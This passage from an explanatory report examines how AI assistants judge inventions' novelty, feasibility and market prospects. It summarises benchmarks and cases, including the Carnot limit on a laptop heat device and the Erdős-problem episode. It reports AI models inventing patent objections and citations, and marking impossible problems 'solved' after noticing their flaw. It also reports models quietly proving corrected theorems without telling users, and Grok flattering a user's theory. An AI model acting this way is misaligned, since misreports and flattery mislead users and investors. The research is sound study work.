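Agents failed to use some of the cited documents they found, which was a separate problem from not finding them. DeepSeek V4 Flash found 44.1% of the cited documents, the second-best result of the 13 models, but used only 24.7%. In one case, an agent's search returned the examiner's document, but the agent never opened it. Training seems to help with both problems. After the researchers trained the small Qwen3.5-4B model on about 3,000 examples of good searches, the share of cited documents it found rose from 23.2% to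 38.7%, and the share it used from 12.0% to 18.2%.

### Comparing a claim with one document

Even when a model is given the right document, it often gets the comparison wrong. Knappich and colleagues tested this with FiNE-Patents, a set of 3,658 claims from European applications in computing and related fields. About half were original claims that an examiner had rejected for lack of novelty, and the rest were claims from granted patents, typically after the applicants had narrowed them. The models received each claim with the closest earlier patent, so they did not have to search for it. These earlier patents averaged more than 11,000 words.

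The best model judged 70.7% of the claims correctly, where guessing would get about half right. A much simpler program, trained on the text of the claims and given no prior art, judged 75.2% correctly.

Nobody can judge novelty without looking at what came before, so the simpler program must have used a shortcut. The researchers traced it partly to wording. Applicants add phrases such as "wherein" and "characterized in that" when they narrow a claim to overcome an objection, so those phrases are more common in claims that an examiner eventually accepted. The large models didn't seem to rely on the shortcut. On 278 claims chosen because the shortcut failed on them, the best model still scored 67.5%. That score is mildly encouraging, but the shortcut is a reason to distrust high scores on novelty tests unless somebody has checked the tests for such shortcuts.

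The researchers also looked at individual features. Working through one feature at a time, the best model caught 82% of the wording that applicants had later added to make their claims new, but only 54% of what it marked as new was wording of that kind. It did worse at pointing to evidence. It found 39% of the passages the examiner had cited for a feature, and only 17% of the passages it picked were ones the examiner had cited. The 17% probably understates the model's accuracy, because an examiner who has found one good passage doesn't need to cite the others.

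Judging a claim feature by feature, as examiners do, did not improve the overall verdict. The largest model was correct 69.1% of the time when it judged the whole claim at once, and 63.3% when it judged the features separately.

The most worrying result for an inventor is how much the verdict depended on the set-up. One version of a mid-sized Qwen model, which answered without first reasoning at length, classified 3.2% of the claims as novel. Another version of the same size, which reasoned first and examined each feature separately, classified 88.5% of the same claims as novel. Both versions did only slightly better than chance. An inventor with access to both could pick the verdict in advance by choosing which version to use.

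### Bad examiners, good advocates

PatRe found that models were harsh patent examiners, which a simple bias toward pleasing inventors would not predict. Wang and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models, to write the examiner's response at each stage of an application. When the real examiner had accepted the claims, the models often invented conflicts with the prior art to justify rejecting them. On novelty, their fabrication rate (objections the examiner had not made) was 47.5%, and their omission rate (real objections they missed) was 40.3%.

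The models' decisions were poor overall. The best model chose the same type of decision as the examiner 52.8% of the time. Acceptances made up 44.6% of the examiners' responses, so a program that accepted everything would have come fairly close to that score. These were mostly small or older models, and the stronger ones in PatEx-Bench may be less prone to inventing objections.

The same models were much better at arguing for the inventor. The researchers also gave them the examiner's objections and asked for the applicant's reply, and another model graded the results from 1 to 10. GPT-5-mini scored 8.71 for the soundness of its replies, but 3.07 for the soundness of its examinations when given the relevant documents. Part of this gap must come from the tasks, since answering an objection is easier than discovering one. The examinations still scored 7.77 for clarity and 7.84 for style, so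 a bad examination can read almost as well as a good one.

The way an inventor asks also matters. "Is my device new?" calls for the judgment of an examiner. If the inventor instead says "Explain how my device differs from this patent", the model will probably do a good job of arguing the inventor's case. Every sentence of that answer could be accurate without being evidence that the device is new, because the inventor asked only for the differences.

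### Scores that bunch in the middle

Patent law gives a yes or no for each claim, but inventors often want to know how original an idea is. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built a test of this called RINoBench. They took papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2022 and 2023, along with the expert reviewers' novelty scores, and kept only those on which the reviewers roughly agreed. A model then briefly summarized the idea in each paper. The test contains 1,381 ideas, scored from 1 (every aspect of the idea already exists) to 5 (the idea is highly innovative).

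In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) then tried six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on the 277 ideas set aside for testing. Each model received the idea and summaries of related work, averaging about 25 per idea, and had to give a score and a short explanation.

The scores bunched around 3 and 4. Five of the six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, did not correctly identify a single 1 or a single 5. Gemini 3 Pro managed a few. On average the models were between 0.8 and 1.0 points away from the experts, which sounds close until one compares it with a program that answers 3 every time. The experts gave 15 of the test ideas a 1, 60 a 2, 87 a 3, 81 a 4 and 34 a 5, so that program would be off by

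(15 × 2 + 60 × 1 + 87 × 0 + 81 × 1 + 34 × 2) / 277 ≈ 0.86 points.

By this measure, the models were about as accurate as a program that never reads the idea.

Claude Opus 4.5's written explanations were much better than its scores. It reproduced about 80% of the experts' points about what was already known and 69% of their points about what was new. In one example, the experts gave a 1 to an idea for using neural networks to learn Green's functions, a tool for solving certain equations. Like the experts, Claude wrote that the core components were "well-established in the literature", but it gave the idea a 3 and called it "a somewhat novel synthesis". In another, the experts gave a 5 to an idea that linked two properties of a model for the first time. Claude noticed that earlier work had not made the connection and gave the idea a 4.

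These models overrated the weak ideas and underrated the strong ones. Flattery alone doesn't explain this, because it would raise every score. One possible reason is that a middling score is safe, since it can never be more than two points off on a five-point scale. Schopf and colleagues also got more accurate scores from open models by reading a judgement from their internal activity, which suggests that this activity contained some relevant information that the models' own scores didn't reflect.

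The test doesn't rule out flattery, because nobody told the models that the idea belonged to the person asking. The studies in the previous section found that models soften their criticism when they address the author, so an inventor may get a middling verdict that flattery has raised a little. Middling verdicts and flattery need different remedies. Training a model to give lower scores across the board would make its verdicts on weak ideas more accurate, but the model would underrate excellent ideas even more.

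Middling verdicts are also easy to quote. The researcher with the Green's functions idea could drop one word from Claude's phrase and advertise a "novel synthesis", although the experts thought nothing in the idea was new.

### What "I found nothing like it" is worth

An assistant that finds no prior art will often say so. How much this should change anyone's mind about whether the invention is new depends on how likely prior art was to begin with and how good the search was.

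Suppose that 70% of ideas like the laptop device have defeating prior art, meaning a document that would show the idea is not new. Suppose also that when such a document exists, the assistant's search finds it 49% of the time. Out of 1,000 ideas:

- 700 have defeating prior art. The search finds it for 343 of them and misses it for 357.
- 300 have none, so the search finds nothing.

That makes 657 blank searches, and in 357 of them, or about 54%, somebody has already disclosed the idea. The search was worth doing, since it brought the chance of prior art down from 70%, but "I found nothing like it" sounds much more reassuring than a 54% chance that the idea already exists.

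Both inputs are illustrative. The 70% is invented, and the 49% is the share of cited documents that Claude Opus 5 surfaced in PatEx-Bench, which is different from the chance of finding a document that defeats the idea. Some documents that examiners cite can't defeat an idea on their own, and when several could, a search needs to find only one. Patsnap, a company that sells patent search software, tested its search agent on 340 cases. The agent retrieved only 37% of the "X documents", which patent offices count against a claim on their own, but it found at least one in 85% of cases. With 85% in place of 49%, the chance that prior art exists after a search finds nothing falls to about 26%. The 85% deserves some caution because Patsnap was testing its own product, and a 26% chance is still high for somebody about to spend their savings.

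If a second search had its own 49% chance of finding an existing document, a second blank result would lower the chance that one exists from 54% to about 38%. The actual drop is probably smaller, because the same assistant is likely to try similar words in similar places and miss the same document for the same reason. A search by a professional, or in a different collection, is more useful than a repeat.

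An assistant might also answer without searching. In PatRe, models that had no documents often made up their citations. If an assistant would recall the document that disproves novelty only 10% of the time (another invented figure), then "I'm not aware of anything like this" would lower the chance of prior art only from 70% to 68%. The sentence sounds much like a report of a real search, so to be honest, the assistant has to state whether it searched and what the search covered.

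Even when a search finds similar earlier work, it doesn't settle whether an invention will be judged new, because examiners differ in how strict they are. *Who Gets a Patent* found that US examiners apply stricter novelty standards to applications from small firms. In the study's simulations, AI-assisted searching raised rejection rates for both large and small firms and widened the gap between them. An independent inventor who hears "probably new" from an assistant may therefore face a stricter standard than a large company would with the same idea.

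### The Erdős problems that were already solved

In October 2025, staff at OpenAI mistook a successful search for a discovery. The search concerned problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, many of which remain unsolved. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, tracks them on a website.

The first claim was accurate. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote on October 12 that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". It had "solved" an Erdős problem by realising that somebody else had solved it 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke, another mathematician, added that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven more. Then Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reported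 that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the website, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a paper with a solution. According to an explanation quoted on Slashdot, GPT-5 "found references, which solved these problems". Weil deleted the post.

Like a good patent searcher, GPT-5 had found prior art that an expert had missed. People who work with these models for a living then changed the description as they passed it on, from "listed as open", which describes one person's knowledge, to "previously unsolved", which is a claim about all of mathematics. An inventor who turns "I found no similar product" into "the first of its kind" makes the same mistake, with more money at stake and less chance that somebody like Bloom will read the claim.

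OpenAI was more careful seven months later, when it announced that one of its models had disproved an old Erdős conjecture. According to *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026), the company published supporting remarks from outside mathematicians, including Bloom, alongside the announcement.

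## Judging whether it will work and whether it will sell

A novelty search can draw on existing documents, but nobody has yet written down whether the laptop device works or whether people will buy it. A few lines of physics can answer much of the first question, and current models can give the relevant physics, though their verdicts don't always reflect it. On the second question, some of the most useful evidence comes from a Canadian programme that graded inventions long before chatbots existed.

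### How much power is in the waste heat?

Suppose the outside of the laptop is at 45°C, the room is at 25°C, and the laptop gives off 40 watts of heat. A device that turns this heat into electricity is a heat engine. It takes in heat on its hot side, converts some of it, and releases the rest on its cold side. The second law of thermodynamics sets the least it can release. If the device takes in heat *Q*h at temperature *T*h and releases heat *Q*c at temperature *T*c, then

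*Q*c / *T*c ≥ *Q*h / *T*h

The electricity is whatever remains, *Q*h − *Q*c, so the share of the heat that the device can convert is at most

1 − *T*c / *T*h

This is the Carnot limit, and it applies to every heat engine, whatever its design. The temperatures have to be in kelvin, which count from absolute zero, so 45°C is about 318 and 25°C is about 298:

1 − 298 / 318 ≈ 6.3%

At most, then, the device can recover 6.3% of 40 watts, or 2.5 watts.

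The inventor's claim needs much more than that. Nearly all the electricity a laptop uses ends up as heat, so a laptop that gives off 40 watts is also drawing about 40 watts. For the same battery to last 30% longer, the draw on it has to fall to 40 / 1.3, or about 30.8 watts, and the device has to supply the other 9.2. That is more than three times the limit. Even a perfect device would stretch ten hours only to about ten hours and 40 minutes. (A laptop working this hard would empty most batteries long before ten hours, but the percentages are the same at any wattage.)

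The inventor might object that some laptops run hotter. At 60°C the limit rises to 10.5%, still less than half of what the claim requires. The surface would have to reach about 114°C before 30% became possible even in theory.

Real thermoelectric generators fall far short of the Carnot limit. Engineers rate the materials by a figure of merit called ZT, and a ZT of 1 is good near room temperature. With that value, the standard formula gives about 18% of the limit. Here that is 0.4 watts, or roughly seven extra minutes in ten hours. This assumes that all the heat flows through the clip, but some of it wouldn't.

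### Calculation, test or neither

The calculation shows that the 30% claim is false, but it can't confirm a smaller claim, because a device can be consistent with every law of physics and still not work. Other claims about the same device need other kinds of evidence.

| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| It turns waste heat into 30% more battery life | Calculation, which rules it out |
| It adds seven minutes | Many timed runs, with and without the clip |
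| It doesn't make the laptop run hotter | Measuring the processor's temperature |
| 5,000 people will pay $60 for it | Neither, until it is on sale |

Seven minutes in ten hours is about 1%. Two ordinary runs of the same laptop could easily differ by more than that, so one run each way would prove very little.

Suppose the inventor runs the test and the laptop lasts 30% longer. The measurement may be correct, but the Carnot limit would rule out waste heat as the cause. Perhaps the screen was dimmer on the second run, or the clip contains a battery. A clip with a battery might be a good product, but it would be different from the one the inventor described.

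Many technical claims don't get such a clear answer. For *SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 197 claims about materials science, rated how feasible each one was on a five-point scale, and explained their ratings. An honest verdict on feasibility will often fall near the middle of such a scale, and the explanation then matters more than the rating.

### Finding the flaw and carrying on

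Current models should have no trouble with the Carnot calculation. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-marked six physics benchmarks and found wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions and marking mistakes in all of them. After they corrected these, GPT-5.6-Sol solved over 90% of the problems in each set within four tries.

But those problems all had answers. An inventor's question may contain a claim that can't be true, and the assistant then has to reject the question. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was solvable. The researchers made the other impossible by changing one value or assumption, for example by loading a beam past the point where it collapses. The prompt didn't warn the models about this, and each reply had to report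 "solved" or "cannot solve".

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Being good at mechanics helped less than one might expect. Claude Opus 4.8 solved more of the 25 ordinary problems than GPT-5.5 (19 versus 16) but rejected only seven of the impossible ones, while GPT-5.5 rejected 28.

Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 accepted 12 impossible problems between them. In 11 of those replies, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem, and still reported the original as "solved". One problem included a gauge reading which showed that the end of a beam had moved down, when the physics required it to move up. Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, ignored it, and marked the problem solved. An engineer who read the whole reply would have learned about the flaw,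 but a program that read only the word "solved" would have missed it. An investor who sees one sentence of a longer verdict is in much the same position as the program.

The same researchers then checked whether poor arithmetic was to blame. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave twelve models designs for beams and spinning disks, each a known amount above or below the load or speed that would destroy it. The models had to answer several questions about each design and report whether they had solved the problem. In separate conversations, the researchers asked only for the limit. The table shows five of the models.

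| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected | Valid designs wrongly rejected | Limits calculated accurately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 38 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 38 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 0 of 38 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 18 | 0 of 38 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 of 20 | 10 of 18 | 18 of 38 | 8 of 10 |

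Opus 5 calculated every limit accurately when asked for it, yet accepted 19 of the 20 impossible beams, including some loaded 10% to 30% beyond collapse. This was partly because the questions left one assumption about the beam's support unstated. When the researchers added it and reran the test, Opus 5 still accepted 15 of the 20.

Asking a narrower question helped most. On a new set of designs, the researchers asked Opus 5 only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. It rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the valid ones. When they asked for a full set of answers about the same designs, it accepted 21 of the 40 impossible ones, even though it stated in ten of those 21 replies that the design was past its limit.

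Suppose an inventor claims that waste heat from a laptop can add 30% to its battery life, and asks for an opinion, a price and a line for a crowdfunding page. The assistant may work out that 30% is impossible, mention it in the third paragraph, and write the line anyway. Asking whether the claim is possible in a separate message would probably get a better answer, though this is an inference from tests on beams and disks. Some of the newest models, such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, rejected every impossible design even when asked for a full set of answers. Others did not, including Claude Haiku 5.5, which rejected only seven of the 20 impossible beams.

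GPT-6-Luna also made the opposite mistake, rejecting nearly half of the valid designs. A test with only impossible designs would have missed this and made the model look quite careful. An inventor with a sound idea would be worse off with GPT-6-Luna than with Opus 5.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) suggests why a model might accept a false claim. Models tended to adopt unsupported premises they could use in the task and ignore equally unsupported ones they couldn't. "30% more battery life" is easy to use, because a model asked how long a ten-hour laptop would run with the device only has to multiply ten by 1.3.

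### Proving things that are false

The same problem occurs in mathematics, where a false claim is false beyond argument. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into 504 plausible but false statements, had a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist check and refine them, and asked ten models to prove them. GPT-5 produced a "proof" for 29.0% of the statements, the lowest rate of the ten, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 70.2%.

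Most of the models did worse on problems that were too hard for them. On problems that required a full proof, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it couldn't. Similarly, the less a model understands a device, the more likely it may be to go along with the inventor's description.

Telling the models to check the statement first helped a good deal, lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by about 34 percentage points. But most of the improvement came from replies that corrected the statement and proved the true version without telling the user that anything was wrong. An assistant that did this for the laptop device might read "30%" as "a little" and give a favourable verdict on a different device from the one the user proposed.

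The models were also less critical of claims that appeared to be their own. In another experiment, Petrov and colleagues edited the conversation so that the false theorem seemed to be the model's suggestion, and the rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 percentage points. Many inventors develop an idea with an assistant over a long chat and then ask in the same chat whether it is any good, so the assistant would be judging partly its own suggestions.

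These were 2025 models, and newer ones are much better at mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the team behind the MathArena testing platform, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad. The paper also includes a test built from false versions of recent research results, and it reports that models still often claim to have proved false statements.

### The Jacobian conjecture

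The fate of the Jacobian conjecture is a good argument against training assistants to reject anything that sounds too good to be true.

The Jacobian conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that use polynomials such as *x*² + 3*y* to turn one list of numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if that determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map must reverse the first. Mathematicians published many mistaken proofs before July 2026, when a counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

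Anyone who had heard only that a chatbot had overturned a famous conjecture would have been right to doubt it, but a counterexample like this can be checked without trusting the model. The checker computes the determinant to confirm that it is constant, then finds two inputs that give the same output, which shows that the map has no inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that this one was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

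The more surprising a claim is, the more it matters whether it is easy to check. Allan Brooks's theory was easy to check, because if it had really broken modern cryptography, someone should have been able to use it to decrypt a message. The laptop device fails its check within a few lines of arithmetic. If it had passed, the assistant should have suggested the next test, however unlikely the idea sounded.

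### Good on paper

Many ideas can't be checked so quickly, because somebody has to carry them out first. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, measured how much carrying out an idea changes reviewers' opinions of it. They recruited 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea for a study of language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent had generated the other 24. Expert reviewers had already scored the written ideas. Other reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, then scored the finished projects.

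Before the work was done, the AI's ideas averaged 6.00 out of 10 for expected effectiveness, compared with 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards, the AI ideas averaged 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. The drop for the AI ideas was clearly larger than chance would explain, but the final difference between the two groups was not.

The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now very old, so the comparison between AI and human ideas is mostly of historical interest. The more lasting result is that even when experts scored ideas in their own field, their scores for the proposals were in most cases only weakly correlated with the scores after execution. Reviewers of the finished projects noticed weaknesses that nobody had seen in the proposals. An assistant judging an invention from a description is in the same position as the reviewers of the proposals, and another assistant may have polished that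 description.

### The same odds, asked two ways

When an inventor asks whether a product will sell, an assistant can at least give a probability. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested whether such probabilities are consistent. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a neighbourhood clothing shop that is thinking of selling online, and asked 16 models for the chance of success. Separately, they asked for the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100, and the score for each scenario is

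P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

If a model gives the shop a 60% chance of success and a 50% chance of failure, it scores 60 − 50 = +10.

Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive average, which the researchers call optimistic. GLM-4.7-flash scored highest, at +16.6, and GPT-5.4 scored +10.0. The only negative scores were −5.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

"Optimistic" is a misleading name for this. The formula is the same as P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two answers doesn't change the score. A model that gave the shop a 50% chance of success and a 60% chance of failure would also score +10. In a smaller run, GPT-5.4's answers averaged about 54% for success and 55.5% for failure, which isn't optimistic. A positive score means that a model gives too high a number to whichever outcome the question mentions. The score doesn't measure accuracy, because the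 scenarios are invented and have no real outcomes.

The result still matters to inventors, because they mostly ask about success. When they do, GPT-5.4 gives a figure that is on average about ten points higher than its answer about failure implies. Someone who wants a good number to quote can usually get a higher one just by asking about success, as most inventors already do.

Cho and Koshiyama also looked for ways to change the scores.

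- When a scenario stated the base rate, for example that an investor funds 10% of applicants, every model repeated it and the gap disappeared. That is an easy test, since the answer is in the question, but it does suggest giving the assistant a base rate to start from.
- A warning in the prompt about optimism bias lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate by 3.6 points, which the researchers count as removing about a third of the bias. They tried this on no other model.
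- Changing who was in the scenario, from "a person" to "you" to a close friend asking for advice, moved the scores of the models tested by less than two points.

The last result separates this bias from the sycophantic praise described earlier, which depends on whom the model is talking to. The separation is only partial because no version had users present the idea as their own. An inventor might therefore get both an inflated probability and flattery.

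One extra sentence in the description had a much bigger effect. A favourable sentence, such as one saying the founder had ten years of industry experience, raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points, and an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. Inventors write their own descriptions, and will naturally mention their experience and leave out earlier products that didn't sell.

The form of the question also affected the models' answers. In a pilot with seven models, the researchers asked how strongly each would recommend a plan and, separately, how strongly it would recommend the alternative. For six of the seven, the two answers added up to well under 100, so those models recommended neither option strongly. An assistant that gives the laptop device a generous chance of success might therefore still decline to recommend making it.

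### Six times better than what?

Startups have real outcomes, unlike the scenarios in OptimismBench. In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) gave nine models the anonymised career histories of 9,000 startup founders, most of them in the US, and asked which would succeed. Success meant that the company sold or went public at a value above $500 million, or raised more than that from investors. About 1.9% of startups across the market succeed by this definition, and the researchers put the figure at 5.6% for those backed by leading venture capital firms.

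DeepSeek-V3 had the highest precision, with 59.1% of its picks succeeding. The paper describes this as more than six times the baseline, which is the 9% success rate the researchers built into the dataset. Chen and colleagues warn that the multiple may not carry over to a market where success is rarer. Six times the real-market rate of 1.9%, or about 11%, is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many of the model's picks would succeed there.

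A better estimate starts from how often the model picked each kind of founder. DeepSeek-V3 picked 3.0% of the successful founders and, working back from its precision, about 0.2% of the unsuccessful ones. Suppose it did the same with 10,000 startups at the real rate of 1.9%:

- 190 would succeed, and it would pick about 6 of them.
- 9,810 would fail, and it would pick about 20 of them.

About 6 of DeepSeek-V3's 26 picks, or 22%, would succeed. That would be impressive, but the model would have missed 184 of the 190 successes. The 22% estimate is also uncertain, because the published results imply that the model picked only about 42 of 9,000 founders. GPT-4o made many more picks and had the best overall score, but the same calculation gives it a precision of about 7%, not far above the leading firms.

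Some of the apparent skill may come from memory. The researchers removed names and dates because a model might recognise a famous founder and recall what happened. When they hid only the founders' names, GPT-4o's precision rose from 29.1% to 45.8%, and they suspect that recognition explains most of the increase.

This is a reason for caution about a later, more striking result. *From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction* (Kumar, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to turn founders' profiles into 63 features, such as how well their skills matched the business, and feeds these to conventional prediction programs. The system's precision was 10.3 times the baseline, which was again 7% to 9% rather than 1.9%. Its predictions of how much money each startup would raise had an average error below 4%. No investor could be that accurate from early information, and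 the paper describes no step for removing facts that emerged later, so the system may have had hints about the outcome.

Bae, Malberg and colleagues (2026) were stricter about this in *DIALECTIC*. Their system uses GPT-5-mini to collect facts about a startup, write arguments for and against investing, and criticise those arguments over several rounds. They tested it on 259 startups that five venture capital funds had considered in 2021, using only information available at the time. A quarter of the startups later raised a major round of funding.

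The researchers, some of whom work for venture capital firms, report that the system matched the precision of human investors. But the investors had backed only six of the 259 startups, two of which succeeded, so the comparison rests on very little data. On the half of the startups reserved for the final test, the system's ranking scored 0.24 on a measure where a random ranking would score about 0.25. Investors may find the system's arguments useful to read, but on this evidence the arguments didn't help predict which startups would succeed.

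These studies all tested founders and companies, not inventions. *VCBench* would count the laptop device as a failure even if it sold well enough to support the inventor for life.

### What happened to Canadian inventors

The best record for ordinary inventions comes from the Inventor's Assistance Program in Canada. For a fee, its staff rated an invention on 37 criteria, including technical feasibility, production cost and expected demand, and gave it an overall grade from A to E. The economist Thomas Åstebro and colleagues later tracked down the inventors to find out what had happened to the inventions.

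Only 75 of the 1,091 inventions in Åstebro's *The Return to Independent Invention* (2003) had reached the market. That is about 7%, close to the European Patent Office's rough figure of 1 in 11. Of those 75, 60% lost money, so fewer than 3% of all the inventions at least broke even. But six of the 75 earned returns above 1,400%, and an adviser who told every inventor to give up would have steered their inventors away from those profits.

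The programme's grades did much better than that. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported that only five of 411 inventions with the lowest grade reached the market, and none succeeded. Unlike the fraudulent promoters described earlier, the programme was also willing to give inventors bad news. It gave more than 70% of inventions a D or an E, both of which predicted failure.

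The staff were better at ranking inventions than at estimating their chances. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) compared the forecasts for 559 ideas with what happened. Ideas with better forecasts were more likely to reach the market, but the forecasts did not match the actual probabilities. The researchers attributed the mismatch to the staff concentrating on the details of each idea and neglecting the base rate. An assistant that reads a long description of one device could easily make the same mistake. The base-rate result in *OptimismBench* suggests a partial remedy, which is to state the 7% first and then ask how far the invention's details justify moving away from it.

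Even an accurate verdict didn't always change what the inventors did. *Inventor Perseverance After Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) surveyed inventors whom the programme had advised to stop. About a third kept spending money on their inventions, and about half kept spending time. Inventors who were more optimistic, or who had already spent more, were more likely to continue. According to Kahneman, those who persisted doubled their initial losses on average before giving up.

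These inventors had paid for a single verdict from a programme with a good record, and many ignored it. Someone who gets the same bad news from an assistant can describe the invention more flatteringly, ask again for free, and keep whichever answer they prefer.

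## How a private answer becomes public praise

An inventor can turn an assistant's private answer into an advertisement without making up any words. They might ask a leading question, repeat it until the assistant says something nice, try other models, cut the reservations out of the best answer, add the model's or company's name, and publish the result where people, search engines and other models will find it.

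Documented cases are few. There seems to be no verified public example of a pitch deck that quotes a chatbot's verdict on the founder's idea, though pitch decks are usually private. Landymore's *The Former CEO of Uber Kind of Sounds Like He's Losing It* reports a fairly close case, in which Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick said on a podcast that conversations with "GPT or Grok" led to the edge of what is known in quantum physics, but he was describing the conversations rather than quoting a verdict.

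### "99% approved"

The clearest case is *The unified theory solved*, a post on NamePros, a forum for people who trade domain names. A member had developed a theory meant to unify physics, cosmology, biology and mathematics, and posted a verdict on it from Grok, xAI's assistant. In the verdict, dated July 15, 2025, Grok called the theory "a 99% approved unified theory framework", said it solved seven paradoxes, and put its possible economic value at trillions of dollars. Grok also accepted that physics doesn't need photons, although physicists routinely detect them one at a time.

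The member told Grok that it had already understood and rigorously tested the theory, so a favourable verdict was built into the question. The question came after "countless evaluations", and nobody else can know how those went. Grok also cited earlier approval from OpenAI models as a form of cross-validation.

The member said that Grok seemed to have consulted NamePros before the theory's own website. The member had already posted the theory there, so Grok may have treated the member's own posts as outside evidence. The member had also asked Grok whether it would tell other users about the theory.

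The only step missing is cutting the criticism, since the member seems to have published the whole reply, including its advice to publish testable predictions. Publishing it in full didn't help much, because the reply contained hardly any criticism, and "99% approved" doesn't measure anything.

### Ten tries for one rave

Call a verdict a rave if it is enthusiastic enough to put on a crowdfunding page. Suppose a weak idea draws a rave 15% of the time and a strong idea draws one 60% of the time. Both rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. If an idea draws a rave with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one rave in *n* tries is

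1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a weak idea and ten tries, that is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%.

| Tries | Weak idea gets a rave | Strong idea gets a rave | How far a rave favours "strong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 60% | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 39% | 94% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 56% | 99% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 80% | over 99.9% | 1.25 to 1 |
| 20 | 96% | over 99.9% | 1.04 to 1 |

The last column divides the strong idea's chance of a rave by the weak idea's. A reader who sees a rave should multiply the odds that the idea is strong by this number. If one idea in eleven is strong, the reader starts with a 9% chance that this one is. A rave from a single try raises that chance to 29%, while a rave chosen as the best of ten tries raises it only to 11%, even though the quoted sentence could be identical.

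A leading question makes this worse. Suppose it raises the rates of raves to 40% for weak ideas and 80% for strong ones (also invented numbers). A rave on a single try then favors "strong" by only 2 to 1, and at least one rave in three tries favors it by 1.27 to 1. Asking a leading question three times would weaken the evidence about as much as asking a neutral one ten times.

Trying several models gives an inventor more chances at excess praise and lets them find the most generous model. In the SyPr study of excess praise, DeepSeek V4 Flash overpraised in 32% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 12%. If those were the rates for a weak invention, an inventor who asked each model once would get excess praise from at least one of them about 40% of the time.

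The formula probably overstates how often repeated asking gets a weak idea a rave, because some weak ideas are more obviously weak than others. If half of them never drew a rave and the other half drew one 30% of the time, the average would still be 15%, but only 49% of weak ideas would get at least one rave in ten tries. The best of ten answers would then favour "strong" by about 2 to 1.

Asking ten times isn't dishonest in itself, and publishing the full tally would be very informative under the original assumptions. Six raves out of ten would favour "strong" by about 200 to 1, and three out of ten would favour "weak" by about 3 to 1. That information is lost when the inventor publishes only one rave.

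### Cutting the answer and adding a name

Suppose the assistant tells the laptop inventor, "If independent tests confirmed the 30% figure, this would be a breakthrough for mobile computing, but the figure exceeds what thermodynamics allows." The inventor puts "a breakthrough for mobile computing" on the crowdfunding page. The quote is accurate, but it leaves out the assistant's statement that the 30% figure is physically impossible.

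The inventor then adds "ChatGPT" under the quote. A blogger who repeats the line may write "OpenAI's ChatGPT", and the next person may write "OpenAI". The source sounds more authoritative each time, with no new evidence about the device. Advertising law and AI companies' terms restrict some of this.

Marketers value being mentioned by a chatbot. One, writing in Entrepreneur's *This Simple Strategy Got ChatGPT to Recommend My Business to People*, calls a mention by ChatGPT "an implied endorsement", arguing that buyers see AI as unbiased. An endorsement is an advertising message that readers take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. A chatbot's name can give that impression even when the advertiser wrote the question and picked the answer.

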